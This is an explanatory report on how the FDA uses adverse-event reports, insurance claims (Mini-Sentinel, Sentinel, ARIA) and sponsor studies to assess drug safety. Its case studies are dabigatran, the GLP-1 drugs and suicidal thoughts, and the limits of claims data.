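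Dabigatran, made by Boehringer Ingelheim, came in a fixed dose and required no such tests. The FDA approved it in October 2010, based mainly on one trial, RE-LY, which randomly assigned 18,113 patients to warfarin or to one of two doses of dabigatran. Patients on the higher dose, 150 mg twice a day, had fewer strokes than those on warfarin and about the same rate of major bleeding (3.11% a year against 3.36%). They bled less often in the brain but more often in the stomach and intestines.

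European regulators later approved both doses for these patients. The FDA refused the lower one, 110 mg, because it feared that doctors would overuse it, leading to avoidable strokes. It also asked for a 75 mg dose for people with severe kidney disease, although no trial had tested that dose in patients with atrial fibrillation.

The FDA soon received many reports of bleeding. According to *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013), the agency had expected some, since blood thinners cause bleeding, but the rate of reports was unusually high and exceeded the rate for warfarin. In 2011 the FDA received reports of 542 deaths among patients on dabigatran and 72 among patients on warfarin, according to QuarterWatch figures cited in *Dabigatran* (Cohen, 2014). The patients with serious or fatal bleeds had a median age of 80. Where the reports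 gave enough detail, about two-thirds of the fatal bleeds occurred within a month of starting the drug.

These counts can't be a fair measure of the difference in risk. In the insurance records that the FDA later searched, about five people started warfarin for each person who started dabigatran. If the death reports had reflected the true risk, a new patient on dabigatran would have been more than 35 times as likely to die as a new patient on warfarin. A difference that large would almost certainly have shown up in RE-LY, which had about 6,000 patients in each group. Doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so they had little reason to report another case and more reason to report bleeding on a new drug.

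The reports could still have pointed to a smaller problem, perhaps among patients unlike those in the trial. Boehringer's marketing data showed that 30% of dabigatran patients were 80 or older, compared with 17% in RE-LY. FDA staff read the reports and found no new risk factors for bleeding and little sign that doctors were misusing the drug, according to MM+M (2013). The agency made its review public in December 2011 and said it was also using Mini-Sentinel to compare the two drugs (FDA, *Safety review of post-market reports of serious bleeding events*, 2011).

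### The Mini-Sentinel comparison

Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* describes the comparison. The insurers received the query program on August 1, 2012, nearly eight months after the FDA's announcement. The program searched for people with atrial fibrillation who started either drug between dabigatran's approval and the end of 2011, and who had taken neither in the previous 183 days. It then counted those who went to a hospital or emergency department with bleeding in the gut or brain while they had pills left, or within ten days of running out.

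Excluding people who had recently taken warfarin removed more than half of the patients on dabigatran and left 10,599. These patients had 16 gut bleeds, or 1.6 per 100,000 days of treatment, while the 43,541 patients on warfarin had 160, or 3.5 per 100,000 days. The dabigatran patients had 8 brain bleeds, or 0.8 per 100,000 days, and the warfarin patients had 109, or 2.4 per 100,000 days.

In November 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher on dabigatran. Ross Southworth and colleagues later called the bleeding reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting" (quoted in Husten, 2013, *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran*). They thought the large number of reports came from attention to the new drug rather than from an unusual danger.

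But the program had compared the two groups without adjusting for differences between them. The FDA officials acknowledged this, noted that nobody had reviewed the patients' medical records in detail, and said that two adjusted studies were under way. The lack of adjustment mattered because doctors tended to give dabigatran to younger patients with healthier kidneys, who were less likely to bleed on any drug. An invented example shows how this could hide a real risk:

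| | Gut bleeds per 1,000 person-years on dabigatran | Gut bleeds per 1,000 person-years on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 75 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Patients 75 and over | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone, if 80% of dabigatran patients and 40% of warfarin patients are under 75 | 20 | 28 |

In this example, dabigatran causes 25% more bleeding in each age group. Yet the overall bleeding rate is 29% lower on dabigatran, because most patients taking it are younger.

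The randomised trials gave critics good reason to suspect something like this. In pooled trials comparing the two drugs, patients on dabigatran had 1.41 times the risk of gut bleeding (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.55), according to NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*. Mini-Sentinel had found that the rate on dabigatran was less than half the rate on the other drug. The trials assigned patients to the drugs at random, so their result was much more credible on this point.

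Moore and colleagues also objected that the study period had ended too soon after approval, so the query found only 19 gut bleeds on dabigatran even when it included patients without atrial fibrillation. They were wrong to complain that the claims data lacked patients' age and sex, because Mini-Sentinel published its counts separately by age and by sex. However, the program didn't use that information to adjust the comparison. Two of the three critics had worked as expert consultants in lawsuits against drug companies, though their point about the small number of bleeds is correct and easy to check.

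### The Medicare study

David Graham, who had studied rofecoxib and rosiglitazone, then worked with other FDA and Medicare staff to lead a much larger comparison. They looked at Medicare patients aged 65 or older with atrial fibrillation who started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and the end of 2012. They used propensity scores to match 67,207 patients on dabigatran with the same number on warfarin. The matched groups were nearly identical in age, sex, kidney disease, earlier bleeding, other medicines and many other recorded characteristics.

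The researchers stopped following patients who had been out of pills for more than three days, because dabigatran leaves the body quickly. About half of the patients filled only one prescription, so the average follow-up was just over three months. Even so, the study covered 37,587 person-years and 1,136 major gut bleeds, compared with 176 gut bleeds in Mini-Sentinel.

The FDA (2014) published the main results that May as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A hazard ratio of 1.28, for example, means the event occurs at a 28% higher rate. The table shows Mini-Sentinel's rates in the same units, with ratios and confidence intervals calculated from its counts.

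| Study and type of bleeding | Rate per 1,000 person-years on dabigatran | Rate per 1,000 person-years on warfarin | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sentinel, gut | 5.7 | 12.8 | 0.44 (0.26–0.74) |
| Medicare, gut (major bleeds only) | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
| Mini-Sentinel, brain | 2.8 | 8.7 | 0.33 (0.16–0.67) |
| Medicare, brain | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |

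The studies had closely matching results for bleeding in the brain but conflicting results for bleeding in the gut. The Medicare results were in line with the trials on both. Medicare patients on dabigatran also had fewer strokes caused by clots (hazard ratio 0.80) and fewer deaths (0.86) than those on warfarin, while heart attacks were about equally common. Treating 1,000 such patients for a year with dabigatran instead of warfarin would mean about eight more major gut bleeds, six fewer brain bleeds and three fewer clot-related strokes. The overall rate of major bleeding was about the same on both drugs (0.97).

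The FDA suggested that Mini-Sentinel's result on gut bleeding might differ because its patients were younger, since about a third of those on dabigatran were 65 or under. Age did matter in the Medicare study, where dabigatran clearly increased gut bleeding only in women 75 or older and men 85 or older. Women 85 or older on dabigatran had gut bleeding at more than twice the rate of similar women on warfarin.

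But age probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Younger patients should also have had fewer brain bleeds, yet the two studies found similar rates of them. For confounding alone to turn a true ratio of 1.28 into 0.44, Mini-Sentinel's warfarin patients would have had to be nearly three times as prone to gut bleeding as its dabigatran patients before treatment. More likely, confounding, the small number of cases and differences in how the studies identified gut bleeds all contributed. In 2014 the FDA was still looking into the reasons.

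Other adjusted studies also did not reproduce Mini-Sentinel's low bleeding rate. An independent study of Medicare records, with 1,302 patients on dabigatran and 8,102 on warfarin, found more bleeding on dabigatran after adjustment, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Researchers later used Sentinel data to match 25,289 patients on each drug and found no difference in bleeding outside the brain and fewer brain bleeds on dabigatran, NEJM Journal Watch reports.

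So the reports greatly exaggerated the danger but were partly right about who faced it. They described bleeding mainly in people of about 80, and the Medicare study found extra gut bleeding at about that age, especially in women. Anyone who dismissed the reports because of the first claims study would have been wrong about the oldest patients.

The Medicare study also showed how doctors were using the untested 75 mg dose, something no trial before approval could have shown. About 16% of the patients on dabigatran were taking it, but only a third of them had a recent diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and the records specified severe disease for only a fifth of those. Many may therefore have been taking less than the label recommended. The study found no clear reduction in clot-related strokes at this dose compared with warfarin.

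The FDA left the label unchanged because it still considered the drug's benefits greater than its risks. It had asked whether dabigatran, as doctors were prescribing it, was more dangerous than warfarin, and its decision was a reasonable answer to that question. Whether doctors could prescribe dabigatran more safely was a separate question.

### What Boehringer did not share

Boehringer had studied that second question itself. In July 2014 Deborah Cohen, investigations editor of the British medical journal The BMJ, described the company's work using internal documents that had become public through US lawsuits over dabigatran. Boehringer settled those lawsuits for $650 million.

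RE-LY's investigators had measured the amount of dabigatran in the blood of about 9,000 patients. It varied more than fivefold among patients on the same dose, even after researchers left out the 20% with the most extreme levels. In a company model, a typical patient's risk of a major bleed rose from 2–3% at a concentration of 50 nanograms per millilitre to more than 9% at 300, while protection against stroke hardly changed. Patients with very high levels were therefore running a much higher risk of bleeding for little extra benefit, and a blood test could have identified them.

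In August 2011 company employees completed a draft paper that made this point and argued that finding such patients would require monitoring, and that adjusting their dose could improve the balance of benefit and risk. The version published in September 2013 instead emphasised that most patients did well on a fixed dose chosen to suit their individual characteristics. Seven months before it was published, an employee had warned colleagues that publication would make it "extremely difficult" to defend the no-monitoring position to health authorities. One of dabigatran's main selling points was that patients did not need blood tests, as promised in a US advertisement quoted in The BMJ's *Dabigatran and other new oral anticoagulants* (2014).

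In June 2012 the company also circulated a simulation of what would happen if doctors measured each patient's blood level and adjusted the dose. According to Cohen, major bleeds might fall by 30–40% compared with well-controlled warfarin, with little or no effect on clot-related strokes. For someone already taking 150 mg of dabigatran, the more relevant comparison is with that fixed dose. Moore and colleagues report that the simulated reduction in major bleeds was 20% by that comparison, with a slight increase in strokes that could be due to chance. Only 45% of patients would have stayed on 150 mg, and 30% would have moved to 110 mg, the dose that the FDA had refused to approve.

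Boehringer did not give the simulation to the FDA or the EMA. In March 2012, three months before the company circulated it, the EMA asked a group of experts whether doctors should routinely test the blood of patients taking dabigatran. Most voted no, partly because they thought nobody knew the right blood level, although the EMA had already published a range based on the company's figures. The company's slides for that meeting gave the variation in blood levels as about 2.3-fold instead of 5.5-fold, and left out the 2011 draft's suggestion that adjusting doses could help.

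Boehringer Ingelheim replied on the day The BMJ published the investigation. Its *Benefits and Safety of Pradaxa® (dabigatran etexilate mesylate) Repeatedly Confirmed* (2014) describes the simulations as preliminary and exploratory, and states that they did not reliably predict what would happen to real patients. The company said that regulators already had all the underlying data, and that many such hypotheses prove wrong when tested in a trial. It also told Cohen that the published emails had been selected to make it look bad.

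Some of this is fair, since nobody had tested dose adjustment in a trial and no law required companies to share internal analyses. The FDA also had a chance to pursue the question before approval, when one of its outside advisers, the cardiologist Darren McGuire, said at a meeting that fivefold variation seemed very large for a drug that patients would take without monitoring. An FDA pharmacologist answered that the trial results had been favourable in every subgroup, and the agency did not take the matter further.

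The reply is weaker on why regulators shouldn't have seen the simulation. FDA reviewers routinely judge imperfect analyses and could have decided for themselves how far to trust this one. The company's emails also show employees worrying about sales and regulators' reactions, as well as whether the science was sound.

Boehringer cited the Mini-Sentinel and Medicare studies in its defence, but those studies compared warfarin with dabigatran as doctors were then prescribing it. They could not show whether patients would bleed less if doctors measured the level of dabigatran in their blood and adjusted the dose, because hardly any American doctors did this. In the United States, laboratories could use the most suitable test only for research, so insurers had no bills for it and no results. A larger database or better matching would not have helped without enough patients whose doses had been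 adjusted.

The simulation was even further out of reach of insurance claims data, because insurers' records cover what happens to patients and the simulation was a file on a company's computers. The public learned of it only because people had sued. A law requiring companies to hand over safety analyses could bring such files to regulators.

### Suicidal thoughts and the GLP-1 drugs

The FDA now regularly checks safety signals against claims. Between 2022 and 2024, it used Sentinel to evaluate 11 signals that had emerged after approval, according to the Sentinel Operations Center.

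One of the most widely publicised recent signals concerned the GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. The FDA approved the first of them for diabetes in 2005 and later approved three for weight loss: Saxenda (liraglutide), Wegovy (semaglutide) and Zepbound (tirzepatide). All three were approved with a label warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, based on experience with older weight-loss medicines. GLP-1 products approved for diabetes did not carry the warning, even when they contained the same ingredient.

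In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients on GLP-1 drugs. The reports alone could show little about whether the drugs were responsible, because some patients would have had such thoughts without them. In January 2024 the agency announced that a preliminary review had found no link. But it had too little data to rule out a small risk, according to Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026).

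Each trial was too small to detect an increase in suicidal thoughts on its own. The trials averaged about 1,200 participants, so if one participant in 500 had suicidal thoughts (an invented rate), a typical trial would include two or three cases. The FDA therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials from the drugs' development programmes. At the same rate, the pooled trials would include about 216 cases, enough to distinguish an increase of roughly 30% from chance. The agency also ran a study in Sentinel, and it described both analyses in January (FDA, 2026).

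| | Pooled trials | Sentinel study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60,338 on a GLP-1 drug, 47,572 on placebo | 1,161,983 starting a GLP-1 drug, 1,081,155 starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug |
| Who they were | Participants in GLP-1 drug trials | Patients with type 2 diabetes at ten data partners, 2015 to 2023 |
| Who decided which drug they took | Chance | Patients and their doctors |
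| Harm counted | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and other psychiatric problems | Intentional self-harm |
| Result | No increased risk | No increased risk |

The trials also showed no increase in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. The Sentinel data, after adjustment for differences between the groups, also showed no increase in self-harm among patients with both diabetes and obesity. The FDA's review of published studies found no evidence that the drugs caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and The Medical Letter, a newsletter that reviews drugs for doctors, notes similar results elsewhere.

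On January 13, 2026, the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning from all three weight-loss products. Sentinel had helped the agency relax safety measures before. For example, Sentinel analyses informed the FDA's review of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, before the agency ended a special safety programme for the drug in 2025.

The FDA did not say how much weight it gave each source, but the trials were the most relevant to the label decision. They counted suicidal thoughts as well as behaviour, and randomisation protected the comparison from confounding. The Sentinel study had about 20 times as many people, but it counted only self-harm in patients with diabetes, whereas the warning was on weight-loss products. It was most useful as a check that the trials had not missed an increase in serious acts among patients in ordinary care. The spontaneous reports started the investigation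 and probably had little influence on its result.

The FDA's announcement, however, gives neither the number of cases nor the hazard ratios, so readers can't tell how large an increase either analysis might have missed. The trials also studied only people the sponsors had chosen to enrol. If a trial left out people with recent severe depression, for instance, pooling it with 90 others would not show how the drug affected them.

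### What never reaches an insurer

Suppose a woman starts a GLP-1 drug, begins to think about suicide, tells nobody and stops taking it. The thoughts go away. Her insurer can see only a prescription she did not refill, just as it would if the drug had made her sick or become too expensive. Even if she tells her doctor, the doctor may write it in the notes without adding a diagnosis code to the bill.

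An analyst who counts only self-harm can therefore find a rate ratio of 1 even if a drug causes suicidal thoughts, as long as few people act on them. This problem is worse than ordinary missed cases because the study measures a different harm from the one in the reports. Ordinary missed cases leave the ratio unchanged if they are equally common in both groups.

Claims can also miss some self-harm. If someone survives an overdose at home and doesn't see a doctor, no claim is filed. A suicide at home may appear only as the end of the person's insurance unless researchers link the claims to death records. A hospital may treat an overdose without recording that it was deliberate. Claims can also miss drug use, because an insurer's data may not show that a patient took a weight-loss drug if the patient paid for it out of pocket.

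Linking claims to doctors' notes can reveal suicidal thoughts only if patients mentioned them to a doctor. Researchers running a trial can ask every participant the same questions at fixed times, and a spontaneous report can describe thoughts that the patient never told a doctor about. For this kind of harm, a trial or a report may be more informative than millions of insurance records.

### How independent the answers were

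The four questions about independence have different answers for the two issues with dabigatran, and different ones again for the GLP-1 drugs.

| | Dabigatran against warfarin | Dabigatran and blood levels | GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the possible harm? | Patients and doctors, probably reporting mostly through manufacturers | Boehringer's researchers and an FDA adviser | Patients and doctors, probably reporting mostly through manufacturers |
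| Who gathered the record? | Insurers and Medicare | RE-LY's investigators, for Boehringer | Sponsors for the trials, insurers and other data partners for self-harm |
| Who analysed it? | FDA and Medicare staff, with Mini-Sentinel | Mainly Boehringer | The FDA, with Sentinel |
| Who paid, or could compel? | The FDA and Medicare | Boehringer paid, and lawsuits brought out its documents | Sponsors for most of the trials, the FDA for the Sentinel study |

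The comparison with warfarin was the most independent of the three, but its first version was wrong about gut bleeding, and Boehringer's own trial had been right. Being independent of the company did not correct for the fact that patients on dabigatran were younger and healthier. On blood levels, the FDA had the company's data and the power to analyse them, but no one at the agency pursued the question.

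The FDA did its own analysis of the GLP-1 drugs, but it needed data from the sponsors' trials to study suicidal thoughts as well as acts. If the sponsors had not recorded those thoughts, the FDA could not have studied them using the insurance records of 2.2 million patients.

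## How often the FDA can answer a safety question without the manufacturer

US law requires the FDA to consider its own data before it orders a company to study a drug's safety. Section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency impose a postmarketing requirement (PMR) to assess a known serious risk, to follow up a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected risk that existing data suggest. But the FDA must first find that adverse event reports and ARIA, Sentinel's standardised data and programs, will not be enough. The FDA's record of these findings, known as sufficiency determinations, is a fairly direct measure of how often it can answer a safety question without the manufacturer.

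### From a suspicion to an order

Suppose the trials of a new psoriasis drug include a few more serious infections than expected, but too few to show whether the drug caused them. The FDA has to consider its options in a fixed order:

1. It asks whether the adverse event reports it will receive anyway could settle the question.
2. It asks whether ARIA could. If so, the FDA has to run the study itself and cannot order the company to do one.
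3. If neither is enough, it can order the company to carry out an observational study of patients in ordinary care.
4. It can order a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough either.

The FDA makes most of these decisions while it is still reviewing the company's application, so its staff have to predict whether ARIA could answer a question about a drug that is not yet on sale. According to the FDA's *Assessment in Support of the Sentinel System* (2022), staff check whether ARIA can identify the right patients, the drug, the harm and the likely confounders, and whether its programs can run the analysis.

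ARIA is sufficient only if it is adequate on all five points. Insurance claims might show every prescription for the psoriasis drug and every hospital stay for an infection, but ARIA may still be insufficient if a fair comparison also depends on how severe each patient's psoriasis was. When ARIA was insufficient for a safety concern in 2021, it fell short on an average of 2.6 of the five points, so fixing one gap would often have left another.

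### The success rate

By the end of 2024, the FDA had found ARIA sufficient to assess 26 serious risks of 11 drugs and had completed 16 of those assessments, according to the Sentinel Operations Center. From 2022 to 2024, it found ARIA insufficient for 134 safety concerns, 125 of them raised before approval. These counts can't be combined into a success rate because the 26 accumulated over many years and the 134 over only three. They also don't show that ARIA works better for questions raised after approval, because the FDA generally records its reasons only when it orders a study, and it orders most studies at approval.

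The FDA's 2022 assessment has matching counts. They cover requests for observational studies from 2017 to 2021.

| Requests for observational studies | ARIA sufficient | ARIA insufficient | Share sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| About use in pregnancy | 0 | 92 | 0% |
| About anything else | 11 | 42 | 20.8% |
| All | 11 | 134 | 7.6% |

(The 134 here is a coincidence. It counts different decisions from the 134 concerns of 2022 to 2024.)

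The yearly rate peaked at 21% in 2017. In 2021 ARIA was not sufficient for a single request, whether about pregnancy or anything else.

These rates cover only questions that insurance records might answer. The FDA considered between 155 and 196 postmarketing requirements a year, most of them for trials, animal studies or laboratory experiments. It assessed ARIA as an alternative to only 14 to 43 of them a year. Over the five years, ARIA replaced a little over 1% of the studies the FDA considered requiring from companies.

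The rate does not seem to have improved since. At the end of 2021, the FDA was using ARIA in place of a sponsor's study for 22 safety concerns, according to an earlier edition of the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*. Three years later, the total was 26. If both editions counted the same way, ARIA replaced a sponsor's study for about four more concerns in that time and was insufficient for 134, a success rate of roughly 3%.

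The 16 completed assessments also cover only four drugs. Eight are about Ablysinol, an alcohol injection that doctors use to destroy thickened heart muscle, and one of those only measured how often doctors performed the procedure. Five are about a steroid implant for the sinuses, two about a contraceptive ring and one about the immune drug ustekinumab.

The FDA uses ARIA mostly for purposes other than replacing sponsors' studies. *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)* (Maro, Nguyen and colleagues) counts 133 safety concerns that the FDA took up in ARIA between 2016 and 2021, so it pursued about five in six for other reasons, such as a signal that emerged after approval. The FDA has also planned ARIA studies of 22 concerns about six newer products for which it was not considering a postmarketing requirement. Twenty of the 22 are heart attacks,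 strokes or blood clots in patients on four similar immune drugs, which are the kind of events that hospitals bill for.

### Ustekinumab

Ustekinumab (Stelara) suppresses part of the immune system, which can make serious infections more likely. The FDA first approved it in 2009, for psoriasis, and approved it for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, in September 2016. At the 2016 approval, the agency judged that ARIA could assess the infection risk in Crohn's patients and did not require a study from the sponsor.

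Insurance claims were well suited to the question. An infection serious enough to require hospital care produces a bill, and it tends to appear within months, before most patients have changed insurer. Other drugs for Crohn's disease were also available for comparison.

Sentinel finished the study in 2023. The FDA concluded that the label already described the risk adequately and took no action. The sponsor did not choose the patients, gather the data or run the analysis, so the FDA's answer was about as independent as it could be.

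It was also slow, arriving seven years after the approval. A similar study in patients with ulcerative colitis, for which the FDA approved ustekinumab in October 2019, was still in progress at the end of 2024. Part of the wait is unavoidable, because Sentinel can study a drug only after enough insured people have taken it. For seven of 12 ARIA studies planned at approval, the FDA was still only monitoring how many people were using the drug.

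### What the records lack

The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons ARIA was insufficient for studying some safety concerns between 2022 and 2024. Its counts exclude concerns about unexpected harms in pregnancy, and they include a concern more than once if ARIA was insufficient for several reasons.

| What was missing | Concerns affected | Could better data or methods fix it? |
|---|---|---|
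| Laboratory results, vital signs and similar clinical data | 60 | Yes, by linking claims to doctors' records |
| Codes that can identify the condition | 43 | Often not, because doctors' records rely on codes too |
| A validated list of codes | 25 | Often, with research that has to continue as coding changes |
| Details found only in clinical notes | 25 | Partly, with software that reads the notes |
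| Long enough follow-up | 25 | Yes in principle, by linking records from different sources |
| A link to another source, such as dental records | 21 | Sometimes, at considerable cost |
| Use of over-the-counter medicines | 9 | Unlikely |
| Enough patients | 3 | No |
| Detailed hospital data | 2 | Not with claims alone |
| A suitable analysis program | 1 | Yes, and Sentinel has since added TreeScan |

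The largest gap was in the structured data needed to identify a harm, and the missing data were always laboratory results or vital signs. If a drug might raise a patient's liver enzymes, for example, an insurer's records will usually show that a laboratory ran the blood test but not what it found. The studies ruled out by short follow-up were mostly of cancer, as expected given that Sentinel holds an average of about three and a half years of data per patient identifier.

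Sentinel's linked claims and medical records could fill some of these gaps, but they cover far fewer people. Researchers can still use the linked patients to check a larger study. For example, if smoking is equally common among linked patients on each of two drugs, it probably isn't distorting the comparison among the millions of patients whose smoking habits are unknown. Sentinel System (2024), a slide presentation, describes demonstration projects meant to show how the linked network could make ARIA sufficient more often. It classes them as methods projects, and they were not yet a routine part of the FDA's decisions.

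Fixing one problem may not be enough. Of the concerns that failed because codes could not identify the harm or had not been validated, about half also had another problem with identifying the harm.

### When a 90% accurate code list is not enough

Eight of the concerns for which ARIA was insufficient involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection that some immune drugs make more likely. Researchers had validated a method for finding PML in claims, and 90% of the patients it identified had the disease. The FDA still judged ARIA insufficient because it wanted either a review of patients' medical charts or a method developed in people with multiple sclerosis (MS), who would be taking the drugs.

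The 90% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 81.7% to 98.3%, the range you would get if 45 of 50 sampled patients had PML. The figure may also not apply to people with MS, because both diseases damage the brain's white matter and can look alike on a scan. A doctor might therefore record suspected PML in a patient whose MS is getting worse.

Suppose 8 of every 100,000 patients on a new MS drug develop PML, compared with 2 of every 100,000 on an older one. If another six per 100,000 in each group are coded as having PML because it was wrongly suspected, the coded rates will be 14 and 8, and a fourfold risk will look like a 1.75-fold risk. With a more common disease, six false cases would hardly change the ratio.

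The case also shows how narrow the legal test in section 505(o)(3) is, since it covers only whether ARIA is sufficient, and Sentinel as a whole can do more. In 2022 the FDA said that Sentinel could request medical charts, with names removed, for more than 180 million of its enrolment records. For a disease as rare as PML, reading the charts of every suspected case might be manageable. The FDA could therefore sometimes answer a question itself when ARIA is insufficient, but the law does not require it to try before ordering a study from the sponsor.

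### Pregnancy

Sponsors traditionally leave pregnant women out of trials, so the FDA often approves a drug knowing little about its effects on a fetus. It then wants a study that would detect any kind of birth defect or complication, but Sentinel's usual programs test for harms that someone has named in advance. ARIA's data are a smaller obstacle, since Sentinel can link nearly 12 million births to the mothers' records. Of 73 combinations of drug and pregnancy-related harm in the FDA's 2022 assessment, 71 failed at least partly because of the study design or analysis tools.

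ARIA works better when the FDA knows which harm to look for. In 2019, a pregnancy registry suggested that babies exposed to the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil had more heart defects than usual, but the registry included few women and confounding was possible. The FDA ran two ARIA analyses of heart defects and later one of other birth defects, and found no association with the drugs in any of the three.

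TreeScan, which searches for harms that nobody has specified, could in principle close the gap. The FDA is testing this in demonstration projects. It has also committed to set up, by September 30, 2027, a standard process for choosing pregnancy studies.

### When the sponsor does the study

If ARIA is insufficient, the FDA can order the company to study the question, and the answer again depends on data that the company gathers. This order, a postmarketing requirement (PMR), comes with a deadline. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* distinguishes it from a postmarketing commitment, which a company makes voluntarily. The FDA marks a requirement as "fulfilled" once it has reviewed the final report. It marks one as "released" if the study is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful, so an unfinished study does not always mean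 that the company neglected it.

But Hilzenrath found that companies often finish these studies late. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* says it is unclear how far the FDA can ensure that companies finish them on time, and that the results have not consistently informed medical practice as quickly as the agency expected. These problems matter more when the FDA approves a drug on limited evidence, because it is then relying on the later studies.

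ARIA's record is not obviously better. At the end of 2024, ten of the 26 assessments that replaced a sponsor's study were unfinished. At the end of 2021, 79 of the 133 assessments that the FDA had taken up for any reason were unfinished. But the FDA knows why its own assessments are late, and it has no sales to protect by delaying them.

Ordering a study may still be worthwhile. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US* (2026), the time to the first safety action was about a third as long for drugs with a study requirement at approval as for drugs without one (time ratio 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.80). The studies may not be the reason, because the FDA orders them for drugs it is already worried about and might have acted sooner on those drugs anyway.

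### What Sentinel has changed

On December 4, 2025, the FDA gave drug-industry negotiators a tally of Sentinel's results since 2016. The minutes, published as the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), list 784 completed analyses and these effects, among others:

| Effect | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety surveillance activities after approval | 46 |
| Labelling changes | 12 |
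| Presentations to the FDA's advisory committees | 8 |
| Contributions to reviews of companies' applications | 8 |
| Public safety communications | 4 |
| Contributions to ending special safety programmes | 2 |
| Product withdrawals | 1 |

That is one labelling change for every 65 analyses. The ratio understates Sentinel's productivity, because a single study can involve several analyses and many analyses only count patients or prescriptions. Of the 399 queries Sentinel ran between 2017 and 2021, 44 used its standard programs for adjusted comparisons between groups. On the other hand, the FDA credits Sentinel with an effect whenever Sentinel data contributed to a decision, even if other evidence mattered more.

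The minutes do not name the withdrawn product, but it was almost certainly Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in 2011 on condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. That trial finished in 2018 and found no benefit, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Use of Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate*.

The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many women a withdrawal would affect. Among 3.4 million pregnancies that ended in a live birth between 2008 and 2018, Sentinel's analysts found that women had used the injection in 6.5 of every 1,000, or about 22,000 in all. In 73% of those pregnancies, the records showed at least one of three relevant medical reasons for using it. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Makena hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection and its generics*, the FDA withdrew its approval on April 6, 2023, because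 of the failed trial. This is the only withdrawal Sentinel has been involved in, and the decisive evidence that the drug did not work came from a trial.

Sentinel played a larger part in the decision on clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other medicines have not helped. Clozapine can cause a dangerous shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. From 2015 its manufacturers jointly ran a safety programme, required by the FDA, that called for regular blood tests and documented results. The programme protected patients but made the drug harder to get.

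The FDA began to reconsider the programme in September 2023. It used Sentinel to find out who was taking clozapine, how many of them were having the blood tests and how often their neutrophil counts fell too low. Because claims rarely include test results, researchers also used software to search the medical records of patients whose counts had fallen, to speed up chart review. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that documenting and verifying the tests was not necessary for safe use. In February 2025 the FDA announced that it would end the programme, which closed that June.

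Here Sentinel let the FDA check how a programme run by manufacturers was working without relying on their account. The other programme that Sentinel helped to end was for alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome in women. Its maker withdrew it in 2000 after reports of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply. The FDA allowed it back in 2002 with restrictions, which it loosened in 2016. ARIA then showed that rates of ischaemic colitis between 2016 and 2020 were in line with those on the label, which supported ending the programme.

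Sentinel can also inform approval decisions. When a sponsor wanted to sell sotagliflozin to people with type 1 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, the concern was ketoacidosis, a dangerous acid build-up in the blood. Doctors were already prescribing similar drugs to type 1 patients without FDA approval for that use. Sentinel found that the rate of ketoacidosis among these patients had not fallen between 2013 and 2024, suggesting that doctors had not learned to avoid it. The FDA's advisers voted 11 to 3 that the benefits had not been shown to outweigh the risks, and the agency has not approved this use.

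The FDA estimated from Sentinel data that more than half of patients eligible for the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid might be taking a medicine that interacts badly with it, although most could pause that medicine or lower its dose. The FDA put its strongest type of warning on Paxlovid's label. Trials are poorly suited to this question because the answer depends on which medicines millions of ordinary patients already take.

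### Whether this is a small return

A Sentinel study can be useful without leading to a labelling change. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA decided after 17 studies that no action was necessary, as with ustekinumab. If most approved drugs are reasonably safe, most studies should end that way, and a needless warning can put patients off a drug that would help them. But how far a reassuring result can be trusted depends on how well the study can detect harm. Mini-Sentinel's first comparison of dabigatran with warfarin was wrongly reassuring about gut bleeding.

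The FDA interviewed its own scientists for its 2022 assessment. They liked the size and variety of the database but wanted more laboratory results and vital signs, as well as information on smoking and obesity. Some said they had to adapt their questions to fit ARIA's standard programs.

Little evidence suggests that the 2007 law as a whole made the FDA act faster. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US* found no association between the law's new powers and the time to a drug's first safety action. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, however, the time to that action was shorter after the law than before it. These findings are weak evidence about Sentinel, because the law did many other things and the full Sentinel system began only in 2016.

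The drug industry objects to how often the FDA finds ARIA insufficient to answer a safety question. At the December 4 meeting, its negotiators said they would expect ARIA to replace more postmarketing requirements as Sentinel matured. Companies have an obvious interest in this, since they avoid the cost of a study each time the FDA finds ARIA sufficient, but the figures support them. Six days later the FDA answered that most of the insufficiency findings came from the limits of claims data and from gaps in methods, and that its linked health records had shown many of these problems to be solvable.

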